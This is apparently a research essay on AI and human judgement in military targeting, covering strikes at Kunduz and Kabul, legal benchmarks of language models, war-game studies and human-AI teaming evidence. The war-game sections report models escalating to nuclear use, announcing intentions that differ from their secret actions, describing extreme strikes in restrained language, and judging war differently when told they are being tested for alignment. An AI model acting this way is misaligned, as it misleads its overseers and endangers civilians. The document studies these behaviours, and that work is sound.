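The Kunduz hospital was on the US list of places that forces must not attack. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that the aircraft took off 69 minutes early because the mission was urgent, so the crew had not prepared adequately. A communications system then failed in flight, which cut the crew off from updates. When their coordinates led to an open field, they settled on a large building nearby that roughly matched the description of the target.

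They also had evidence that something was wrong. A reporter asked Gen. Joseph Votel, the head of US Central Command, why the crew had kept firing when nobody in the building was firing back (Texas Public Radio, 2016). The US commander on the ground eventually realised the mistake and stopped the firing. Votel attributed the attack to a combination of human errors, process errors and equipment failures (The Intercept, *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings*, 2016).

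The missing context in Kunduz was simple. A program on the aircraft that compared the gun's aim point with the list of protected sites could have warned the crew before they fired, without understanding medicine, the Taliban or the laws of war. The warning would have helped only if the list had been current, the navigation system had worked and the crew had been willing to believe it.

A drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is harder to blame on a missing database check. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and US forces expected another attack. They followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and interpreted the driver's stops and the containers he loaded as preparations for a bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers held water. The strike killed him and nine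 members of his family, seven of them children.

The analysts in Kabul had plenty of context, but it misled them. Loading containers into a car looks more sinister three days after a bombing than in an ordinary week. The Air Force's inspector general blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Software given the same warning about a white Toyota might well have made the same mistake. But a second team that didn't know about the warning, or a program that reported how often ordinary drivers make similar stops, might have given the analysts reason to doubt their judgement.

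### Could a machine do better?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that autonomous systems could eventually behave more ethically on the battlefield than soldiers do. Even imperfect systems could reduce civilian deaths and damage to property if they made fewer unlawful attacks than people.

IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* gives several reasons for the claim in its title. A robot can risk itself to protect a civilian, which some soldiers find hard to do. It need not become angry or frustrated, and it can combine more information in the time available. Robots working alongside soldiers could also record abuses, and their presence might deter some.

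These advantages would matter most to an infantryman who has seconds to decide whether a stranger is about to shoot him. They would have mattered less in Kabul, where the drone's crew were not at risk themselves but were trying to protect people who might have been. Removing fear for one's own life doesn't remove the pressure to prevent an attack on others. Designers could build the same pressure into a machine by setting a low threshold for treating someone as a threat.

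Heller gives Arkin's argument a more exact standard, under which an armed force may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the weapon can comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would. The state that wants to use the weapon has to prove this. Heller thinks machines could meet the standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a dense city. The standard is a good one because it compares machines with real soldiers, who sometimes panic or misread a scene.

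Heller is less convincing on training. He argues that machines can practise in more situations than people can, and that their training can come closer to real combat because it need not reproduce fear, heat or exhaustion. But machines have other weaknesses, and their training has to include the conditions that expose them, such as unfamiliar sensor angles and new kinds of camouflage. Repeated practice in a simulator helps only if the simulator includes the changes that the machine will meet.

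The Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* presents work by Klaudia Klonowska and Woodcock that questions the usefulness of comparing human and AI performance when deciding whether targeting is lawful. A score for recognising vehicles, for example, is weak evidence of whether a commander has met the duty to look for a less harmful alternative. Heller replies that refusing to compare could mean rejecting a weapon that would kill fewer civilians. His argument is strong for tasks whose outcome can be checked, such as telling a tank from a pickup truck.

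The value judgement about the power station has no agreed answer, so nobody can establish whether a person or a machine is better at weighing two deaths against 36 hours, and it is unclear what greater accuracy would mean. Machines may also turn out to be better than people at judgements that do have a right answer. The argument therefore cannot rest only on the premise that people have superior ability.

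### Who can answer for the judgement

ICRC's *AI, war and (in)humanity* (2025) describes people as "the only" accountable agents in international humanitarian law. After the Kunduz strike, the US military disciplined more than a dozen service members, though none faced criminal charges. An armed force can withdraw a faulty program, but it cannot hold the program answerable to victims' families or punish it for recklessness.

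Requiring an accountable person doesn't by itself require a person to judge every target. The accountable person could be the officer who decided to use the system, or possibly someone who designed it. A navy might reasonably hold an officer responsible for activating a missile defence that then fires without further approval. The case for having a person judge nearer the time of the attack is stronger when the facts and values that decide the matter can change after activation. An officer who authorised attacks on power stations last week could not have known whether a 36-hour disruption tonight would save a surrounded unit or achieve nothing.

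Another argument for human judgement is that people can show mercy. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) opposes autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules better than people, because the law permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not require them. A soldier can decide not to shoot a lawful target, and the article considers this ability to do more than the law demands central to limiting war. Heller doubts that it makes war more humane overall. He argues that compassion comes with prejudice and anger, and that sparing people whom the law allows soldiers to kill can also cause harm. Even if the argument for mercy succeeds, it shows that people should keep the power to refuse lawful attacks, not that they are better at identifying unlawful ones.

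The accountable person also needs a real chance to notice errors. Woodcock warns that if a system is too opaque for a commander to foresee a particular error, the law might treat that error as reasonable. If this happened repeatedly, nobody would be accountable for the accumulated errors. A commander who approves the attack on the power station therefore needs to know at least how often the estimates have been wrong and whether they count the patients in the hospital.

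## How language models handle open-ended military judgements

Language models are the strongest challenge to the claim that machines lack context. A vehicle detector works only with the labels its developers gave it, but a language model can process the whole target file, the rules of engagement and the text of Additional Protocol I, and draw on whatever its training data contained about the town. If the analyst in the warehouse example had asked a language model whether the bakers might start early on the eve of a holiday, the answer could well have been yes.

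Testing that claim means checking separately whether the model can state the rule, such as the two-part test for military objectives, whether it can apply the rule to the facts it has been given, and whether it can detect that a fact it needs is missing or out of date. A fluent answer tends to make these abilities hard to tell apart. A lawyer with only the first two would have approved the strike on the warehouse without questioning the file's statement that the bakers' shift started at four.

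### Stating the rule

Models have been able to recognise plain violations of IHL for some time. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes tests in which most models refused more than 90% of requests that openly violated IHL, and the best, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused over 98%. Some also explained which rule the request would break. The paper calls this ability fragile because it may fail in long conversations or under deliberate attempts to get around it.

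Refusals are a poor guide to a model's legal skill, since officers seldom ask for help with an obvious war crime. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models and found that the leading commercial ones refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict but none set in the former Soviet Union, where the violence and the legal problems were similar. They seem to have reacted more to the topic than to the law. Models that behave well on written requests may still behave badly on other tasks. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (Vals AI, 2026) reports that models asked to find targets in drone and satellite images usually complied and often targeted civilians.

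### Applying the rule to a case file

WARBENCH tests models on work closer to a legal adviser's. Li and colleagues built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945 and removed the names of countries, places and weapons. The scenarios include human shields, cultural sites and military positions next to protected buildings. Each tested model recommended a course of action. Three experts in military law wrote checklists of what a lawful answer had to respect, and three language models used the checklists to score the answers.

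Claude Opus 4.6 identified 90% of the legal constraints and complied in 92% of the cases where one applied. GPT-5.4 Pro complied in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. Reasoning at length before answering raised these scores by between 2.5 and about 4 points. When the leading models erred, they tended to misjudge proportionality in complicated cases.

Small models that can run on a laptop did far worse. They complied in 31% to 38.5% of cases, and often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. When the researchers compressed one of the models to use less memory, its compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%. A unit that loses its link to a data centre might have to rely on such a model.

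The largest models can now find the legal problems in a realistic file and usually act on them, which mostly corrects an old failure. Companies have released stronger models since Li and colleagues ran their tests in early 2026. But the three scoring models were also among the nine tested, and no human lawyers took the test for comparison. The score also measures agreement with the checklists, which is reasonable when the issue is a hospital but less so when it is proportionality, where Statman and colleagues found that experts and officers disagreed.

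Li and colleagues also tested how well five models judge legality without a checklist, using 27 recommendations that human experts had already classed as lawful or unlawful. The models agreed with the experts 71% of the time without checklists and 89% with them. The published error rates imply that 14 of the recommendations were unlawful. On average, the models missed 37% of these without checklists and 16% with them. They also wrongly classed 20% of the lawful recommendations as unlawful without checklists and 6% with them. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that models are much better at following a lawyer's checklist than at working out what should be on it.

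In a related result, *Judge AI* (2026) found that models wrote competent legal opinions but were more formalistic than experienced judges, meaning that they stuck more closely to the legal rules. It gave the models a case based on one from the Yugoslavia tribunal. Other researchers had earlier given judges and law students versions of the case that varied the strength of the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed, and the students were also more formalistic than the judges. Formalism may help in deciding whether a warehouse is a military objective, but it helps less in weighing two patients' deaths against 36 hours without a radar, because no precedent settles the answer.

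Legally irrelevant details can also change a model's decision. In an informal test described in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Iranian, although international humanitarian law protects both equally. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so an armed force would have to test the specific model it plans to use.

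### Choosing targets in a simulated war

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute tested how language models choose targets over a series of decisions. He simulated an air conflict among six invented countries, with one model playing all six. In each of 14 turns, every country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30. Half of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. The other half included diplomacy, messages and cyber operations. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 games, ten in each of three settings: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

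Drinkall counted every strike on a civilian target as a breach of distinction, but counted strikes on dual-use targets separately because they can be lawful. To measure harm, he gave each dual-use or civilian target a fixed number of expected casualties, averaged from three real attacks of the past decade. A bridge counted as 5, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210, so a game with one strike on each would average about 82 expected casualties per strike.

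| | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with at least one civilian strike | About 1 in 6 | About 1 in 3 | About 2 in 3 |
| Civilian strikes per game | 0.90 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| Dual-use strikes per game | 14.8 | 16.8 | 17.4 |
| Expected casualties per strike, turns 1–4 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| Expected casualties per strike, turns 10–14 | 23.3 | 22.0 | 37.4 |

Llama 3.1 hit civilian targets in significantly more games than either of the other two models. The models did not differ significantly in how many dual-use targets they struck, and the region made little difference. All three accepted more civilian harm per strike as the war went on.

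Civilian strikes were still a small share of what the models did, since a game could contain up to 252 actions. Because the casualty score is an average per strike, it can be lower even when total casualties are higher. Twenty strikes on bridges score 5 but imply 100 casualties, while a single strike on a railway station scores 30 and implies 30 casualties. The casualty figures are also fixed, so a power station counts the same whatever the time of day and whether it supplies a radar or a hospital.

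Despite the paper's title, the simulation doesn't model the fog of war. Drinkall notes that it leaves out random events and uncertain information, and that making half the options strikes may have encouraged violence. The models sometimes picked a plainly unlawful option when lawful ones were available. No people played the game, so it is unknown whether officers would also have accepted more harm in the later turns. All three models are now old, and a rerun with current models and a group of officers would be much more informative.

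### Escalation in war games

Drinkall adapted his simulation from one in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024). They had one model at a time play eight countries for 14 simulated days, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out.

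That study had no human players, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts. The experts, in 48 teams, played out a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and the models simulated similar teams. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. The two newer models chose more often than the experts to let an AI weapon pick targets automatically, but all three more often chose to hold fire unless fired upon. The simulated team members hardly ever disagreed, and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices, so the models were a poor substitute for a real argument among staff.

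Newer models have also escalated. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight kinds of concession available.

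GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a different result from a different game. The AI players found ways out of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, even after one side received extra weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, but their result suggests that a model's instructions may matter as much as any general tendency to escalate.

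*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) also found more restraint, in a much larger test. It asked eight models to choose among five responses to a nuclear crisis. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, though threats were more common, at 8% to 22%. Part of the contrast with Payne arises because he counted games, while the benchmark counted answers. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged roughly 16 turns. He found a far higher rate than that, so the games themselves must also have affected the results.

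The models in this test were also inconsistent, which a staff officer who asked a question only once would not see. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of these prompts, the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Models may also answer differently when they are told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was about 21, but it fell to 7 when the prompt began by saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. The chance of success mattered most for 17 of the models without this statement, but civilian casualties mattered most for 12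 when it was added. A model that passes an obvious ethics test may therefore weigh the same facts differently in an operations room.

In these games, models became more aggressive under two conditions, an explicit objective and a deadline. Approving a strike on a warehouse is a different decision from starting a war, but targeting staff nearly always work under both conditions. A legal test that omits them probably makes a model look more careful than it would be in use.

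### Noticing what is missing

The evidence is weakest on the third question. Li and colleagues removed sentences at random from their scenarios and scored the quality of the resulting plans. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 out of 1 to 0.74 with 40% of the information removed, and to 0.52 with 60% removed. Its score fell to 0.48 when contradictory reports replaced 40% of the information, a larger drop than when the same share was removed.

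When a scenario had little information left, the models usually failed to become cautious or ask for more. If it had lost its details about terrain and nearby civilians but still gave troop numbers, they often just compared the numbers. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other.

People would also plan worse with 60% of a briefing missing, but the study didn't measure how much worse. Its scoring gave points for choosing targets, allocating forces, timing and protecting one's own troops, but none for saying that the briefing had too little information to act on, so a model that sensibly asked for a new satellite image could have lost points.

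A model can also express a doubt without acting on it. In one of Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" but threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn.

None of these studies tested outdated information, which is the most likely explanation for the strike on the school in Minab. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite a former US military intelligence analyst who said that records of Iranian sites went unreviewed for years, although the rules required a review every three to five years. A language model or a much simpler program could flag such a record if the file showed its date, but not if an earlier step had summarised the record and left out the date. A language model's general knowledge of a town also includes nothing later than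 its training data.

A better test would use pairs of case files that are identical except for one decisive fact. For example, an image showing soldiers in the school could be a week old in one file and three years old or undated in the other. A model would pass only if it approved the attack in the first case, provided the rest of the file supported it, and asked for a new image in the second. Testing it on the second file alone would reward a model that objected to everything.

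### Legal reasons written by a model

Armed forces may already be using models for this kind of work. Air Force Times reported in 2026 that Claude ranked targets inside Maven and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The article gives no source for the claim about legal drafting and doesn't describe what lawyers did with the drafts. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that xAI's Grok, also part of Maven, generated 2,000 of about 5,000 targets that US forces attacked within 96 hours.

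There is a good case for having capable models check human judgements. A model can read every page of a file at any hour and compare a proposed strike with every rule on a lawyer's list. If officers proposed 1,000 attacks, 50 of them unlawful, a model using checklists would catch about 42 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 58 lawful attacks, at the average error rates Li and colleagues found. Without checklists, it would catch about 31 and wrongly flag 190. Using the model with checklists would be well worth a legal adviser's time if advisers would otherwise have missed many of the 42, but the number of false flags without checklists might lead advisers to ignore the model.

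Woodcock and Dorsey, by contrast, argue that language models are built for fluency and pattern completion, and are unsuited to legal reasoning or checking facts. Given the WARBENCH scores, they seem too harsh on the legal reasoning of the best current models. Their concern about facts is much harder to answer, because a well-written justification can rest on an old database entry without any sign of it.

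Fluent language can also make an extreme choice sound moderate. In another of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign and described it as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". This description uses the language of distinction and restraint but includes no estimate of how many civilians the weapons would kill.

Using a language model to draft targeting files may also make weak evidence harder to notice. When a targeteer with little evidence writes the file, it usually looks thin, and the legal adviser can see where to ask questions. A model can write equally confident paragraphs on military advantage, proportionality and precautions whether the evidence is weak or strong. The adviser then has to check the underlying reports to tell the difference, which takes up much of the time the model was meant to save.

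So there is a stronger case for using a model to look for objections than for using it to write justifications. If the model raises a bad objection to the warehouse strike, someone spends a few minutes checking the bakery's hours, whereas the adviser may see no reason to check them if the model writes a persuasive justification from an old file.

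## When a person and a machine together do better than either alone

A legal adviser who uses a model to look for objections still has to tell the good objections from the bad ones. If the adviser does this badly, the two together may be less accurate than one of them alone.

*Complementarity* means that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Many studies test for *augmentation*, an easier standard that requires the team to beat only the unaided person. Suppose an analyst identifies 70% of buildings correctly, software identifies 90%, and the analyst using the software identifies 85%. This is augmentation, because the team does 15 points better than the analyst alone, but it isn't complementarity, because the team does 5 points worse than the software alone. An armed force that tested only the analyst, with and without the software, would not find out that the software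 does better on its own.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity by comparing the errors of the person, the machine and the team, which requires knowing the right answers. A military force can therefore establish complementarity only for past cases in which it has learned the truth, not while an officer is deciding on a target.

### Different mistakes and a good referee

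A person and a machine together do better than either alone only if they make mistakes on different cases and someone can tell which is right when they disagree.

Suppose a person and a machine each classify 100 buildings as military or civilian.

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| Machine wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The person and the machine are both right about 75 of the 100 buildings, both wrong about 5, and disagree about the other 20. If every disagreement were settled correctly, the team would get 95 right. If the person makes the final decision and picks the right side in 60% of the disagreements, the team gets 12 of those 20 right, for a total of 87. That is better than the person's 80 alone but worse than the machine's 90. To match the machine, the person must settle 15 of the 20 disagreements correctly,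 or 75%, which is also what they would score by siding with the machine every time.

More generally, if the team keeps every answer on which the partners agree:

break-even share = ½ + g / 2d

Here g is the gap between the partners' scores and d is the number of disagreements. In the example, g is 10 and d is 20, which gives 75%. A wider gap means the referee must be right more often. If the person's 20 mistakes had included all 10 of the machine's, there would have been only 10 disagreements and the break-even share would have been 100%, so no referee could have beaten the machine.

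Combining human and machine judgements can improve accuracy when the two make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI alone. The people and the models made systematically different errors, which tended to cancel out.

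Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) state in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that when the machine is more accurate than the person, the team beats the machine only if the person is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it. If the person in the example overruled the machine six times and was right four times, the team would get 92 cases right. But the person is right in only a quarter of all the disagreements, so before overruling the machine they need some reason beyond the disagreement itself to think that this case is one of the five where they are right.

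The machine can help by signalling when it is likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested AI advisers that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Participants were more likely to beat both their own unaided score and the AI's when the AI's confidence was more informative. Two equally accurate targeting programs could therefore differ in how useful they are to the officer checking them.

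### What the experiments have found

A person and a machine working together usually do not outperform both the person alone and the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI in October 2026, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Both reviews measure effects in standard deviations, and positive numbers favour the team.

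| Team compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| The unaided person | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the person and the AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The 2026 review covers 420 papers, but its lower figure comes from only the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone. Removing outliers shrinks the loss to −0.20. The researchers checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Even so, the results of two almost entirely separate sets of studies are in the same direction, so better AI has not by itself produced better teams.

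In the 2024 review, the loss from teaming was −0.27 for decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options, but creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, showed a gain of 0.19. The gain was based on 34 results and could have been due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Approving a target is a decision, while drafting a course of action is closer to creation, so teaming may help more with planning than with checking targets.

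Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. Teams beat both by an average effect size of 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when it outperformed people. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows both patterns, using the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the 73% they would have reached by accepting all its answers.

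The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The usual set-up probably contributes too, since a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Someone who mostly keeps their own answers will score close to what they would score alone. If that is already higher than the machine's score, a few good corrections from the machine are enough to beat both, but otherwise the person first has to make up the difference.

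Dividing the work may help more than having both partners answer the same question. Only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate subtasks in advance. In the 2026 review, teams that divided some of the work did better, relative to the stronger partner alone, than teams that did not. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

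The averages also hide some clear successes. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made the final stock orders after seeing a language model's recommendation did about 10% better than whichever of the two did better alone. Such gains can disappear when the person or the machine changes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that AI assistance stopped helping a pool of fact-checkers once practice had raised their unaided accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7%. A military force would therefore have to retest a targeting team after retraining its analysts or updating the software.

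### Trained professionals and soldiers

Many of these experiments used members of the public, who may not represent officers well. Medicine offers better evidence about professionals. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three of the seven, the teams did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone. The table shows one failure and one success. Its last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

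| | Knee MRI scans | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Together | 77% | 80% |
| Disagreements settled correctly | 248 of 507 (49%) | 1,781 of 2,572 (69%) |
| Break-even share | 56% | 58% |

As in the 2024 review, it mattered which partner was stronger. The clinicians were more accurate than the AI in all three successes and less accurate in all four failures.

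Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest that radiologists in the MRI study would have scored higher by deferring to the AI more often. The radiologists kept their own wrong answer in 238 of the 284 cases where only the AI was right, and gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 21 of 223 cases.

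Published military experiments rarely test whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting aid. They tended to reject its advice, especially when collateral damage was high, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that 236 West Point cadets used advice on identifying targets more appropriately than comparable members of the public. Both studies concern how people respond to advice, which matters when a person must decide whether to follow the machine, but neither shows whether the team would outperform the machine alone.

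*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a test at the US Army's staff college that compared a staff of 14 students with two students using AI agents. This comparison can show whether AI saves labour, but not what the two students added, because it did not include the agents working alone. None of the announced results from the Air Force's DASH trials compared an assisted crew with the same tool working alone either.

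Bad advice can make people perform worse than they would alone. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated drone strikes in which 135 participants, all students rather than soldiers, identified enemies and civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. The participants were right 72.1% of the time at first, but 53.8% of the time after the robot disagreed.

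### What a human check on a target adds

These results matter for the common promise that a person will check every target the software proposes. That check is most likely to help when the person has information the machine lacks. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, tested this with house prices. An AI model estimated each price from a table of data, while people saw its estimate and a photograph of the house. Together they were more accurate than either alone.

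In the warehouse example, the drone pilot had the equivalent of the photograph, because the pilot could see that the bakery lights were on, a fact missing from the target file. A legal adviser who reads only a file the software compiled can add much less, and reviewers who rely on the same outdated record as the software may approve the same wrong target.

When a person and a machine rely on the same evidence, the person can also become too confident. Suppose an officer thinks a warehouse is equally likely to store drones or not. An informant then reports drones there, and such a report is four times as likely if the drones are there as if they aren't. The odds that the warehouse stores drones are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the software relied only on the same report, its agreement adds no information. But an officer who treats the software as a second, independent source will multiply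 the odds by four again and reach 16 to 1, or about 94%.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who double-count information they share with an AI. When the two have mostly separate information, the AI still helps. With more overlap, a weak AI can make the person's decisions worse, and when the overlap is very large, it is always best to let one of them decide alone. If the AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, the AI eventually does better alone than with a person in every version of the model. This result follows from the model's assumptions, but it is a reason not to assume that a human check that works with today's software will still help in a few years.

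A person can improve on a machine's decision even when both have the same information. Hemmer and colleagues also found that people and an AI did better together than either did alone in an image-classification task where they processed the evidence differently. A battle manager who knows that clouds interfere with infrared-guided weapons might catch a mistake in a plan without any new data.

An armed force could test whether its reviewers add anything to the software's decisions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes measuring whether human decisions contain information that the machine's decisions have not used. For targeting, investigators could compare past cases that had the same software score and a known outcome. If the targets that reviewers rejected were no more likely to be civilian than those they approved, the review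 added no information beyond the score.

### Why keep a check that lowers accuracy?

Overall accuracy may be the wrong measure for a target check, because hitting a civilian building and missing a military one are very different errors. Suppose that seven of the machine's ten mistakes in the earlier example were civilian buildings it classified as military, and the other three were military buildings it classified as civilian. If the person made the same mistake about three of the seven, and the force attacked only when both classified a building as military, it would hit three civilian buildings instead of seven. But the person would also reject some military buildings that the machine had classified correctly. If there were ten of these, total accuracy would fall from 90 to 84.

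That could still be the better arrangement, since the law requires attackers to treat people as civilians when in doubt. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue that including a person in the decision may be worthwhile if it prevents rare but very serious errors, even when AI is more accurate on average. The drawback is that the force also spares some military targets by mistake, which may include a launcher that goes on firing at a town.

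A separate reason to keep a human check is that someone must be able to answer for an attack. In March 2026, Adm. Brad Cooper of US Central Command wrote that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted by CSET). A state may reasonably accept some loss of accuracy to keep that commitment.

But the extra errors harm people. A team that gets 87 of every 100 cases right instead of 90 makes 30 more mistakes in every 1,000 decisions. If those mistakes are attacks on civilians, having someone responsible is a weak justification, especially if that person had no good way to tell which of the machine's answers were wrong. A commander could reduce the extra errors by ordering reviewers to follow the machine unless they can name a relevant fact that it did not have. The commander would then be answerable for that rule, and the reviewers for looking for such facts. The reviewers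 would need enough time and access to other sources to find them.

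## Relying on the machine too much or too little

A person who checks a machine's advice can accept bad advice or reject good advice. *Automation bias* means following the advice more than its reliability warrants, and *algorithm aversion* means following it less.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an officer approves a strike because the software still labels a school as a headquarters. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. If targeting software usually flags nearby civilians but has no record of the bakery, the targeteer may never look for it.

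Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's wrong advice, and algorithm aversion leads them to reject its good advice, so reducing the first does not necessarily reduce the second. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. An officer who accepts them all accepts ten wrong ones. If a lecture on automation bias leads the officer to reject half of them at random, the officer accepts only about five wrong ones but also rejects about 45 right ones. The officer can reduce both kinds of error only by getting better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

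Accepting wrong advice isn't always a sign of bias. If software is right 99% of the time and an officer has no way to check it, the officer will usually do best to accept its advice, even though it will be wrong one time in a hundred.

### Knowledge of AI and reliance on it

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, used advice on a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then usually saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right, and varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

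As people's background in AI increased, their reliance on it first rose and then fell. Background was measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance that someone would change their answer after AI advice was 20% at the lowest level of background, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% at the highest level. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

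The drop at the expert end is less certain than these figures make it look. The 16% appears to describe a perfect score of 1 on the index, but nobody scored above about 0.9. At that level, the published equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for complete novices. The figures also count every change of answer, whether or not the new answer was better, so they can't show which group relied on the AI the right amount.

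Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of answer changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. Experts may therefore follow advice about as often as novices but choose better when to follow it.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by comparing the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide.

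| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

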